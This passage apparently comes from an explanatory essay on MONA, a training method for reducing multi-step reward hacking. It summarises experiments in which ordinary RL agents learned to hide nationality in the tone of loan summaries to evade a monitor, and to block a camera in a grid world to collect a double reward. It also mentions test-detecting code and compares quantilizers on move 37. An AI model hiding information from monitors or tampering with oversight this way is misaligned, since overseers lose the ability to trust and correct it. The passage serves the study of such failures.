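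In the second experiment, the model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary RL, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's identical ones, and the monitor checking for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the text. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions.

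The third experiment was a toy version of the worry that agents might interfere with the signs of harm. An agent in a small grid world had to push one box into a hole, monitored by a camera. With ordinary RL, the agent learned to block the camera with a box and then push in both boxes for a double reward. With MONA, it pushed in one box and stopped.

The approval has to be based on judgement rather than results. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on how well a frozen copy of the model went on to decide the loans, the model again learned to hide nationality in its summaries. MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing code that detects the tests and prints the expected answers. And it only removes a reason to cheat over several steps, so a model that has already picked up a dishonest character from its training text might still cheat that way.

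The drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseers can't recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to reach with MONA. They still think MONA could produce superhuman systems, because people can often recognise a good step they wouldn't have thought of. They considered MONA probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first.

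The other methods would also have discouraged Move 37. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. At that probability, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would have played it at most 1% of the time, and a policy with an anchor would have had to diverge from that anchor by 9.2 nats to play it with certainty. The same limits would have applied to a disastrous move with the same human probability, because these methods measure only how unusual an action is.
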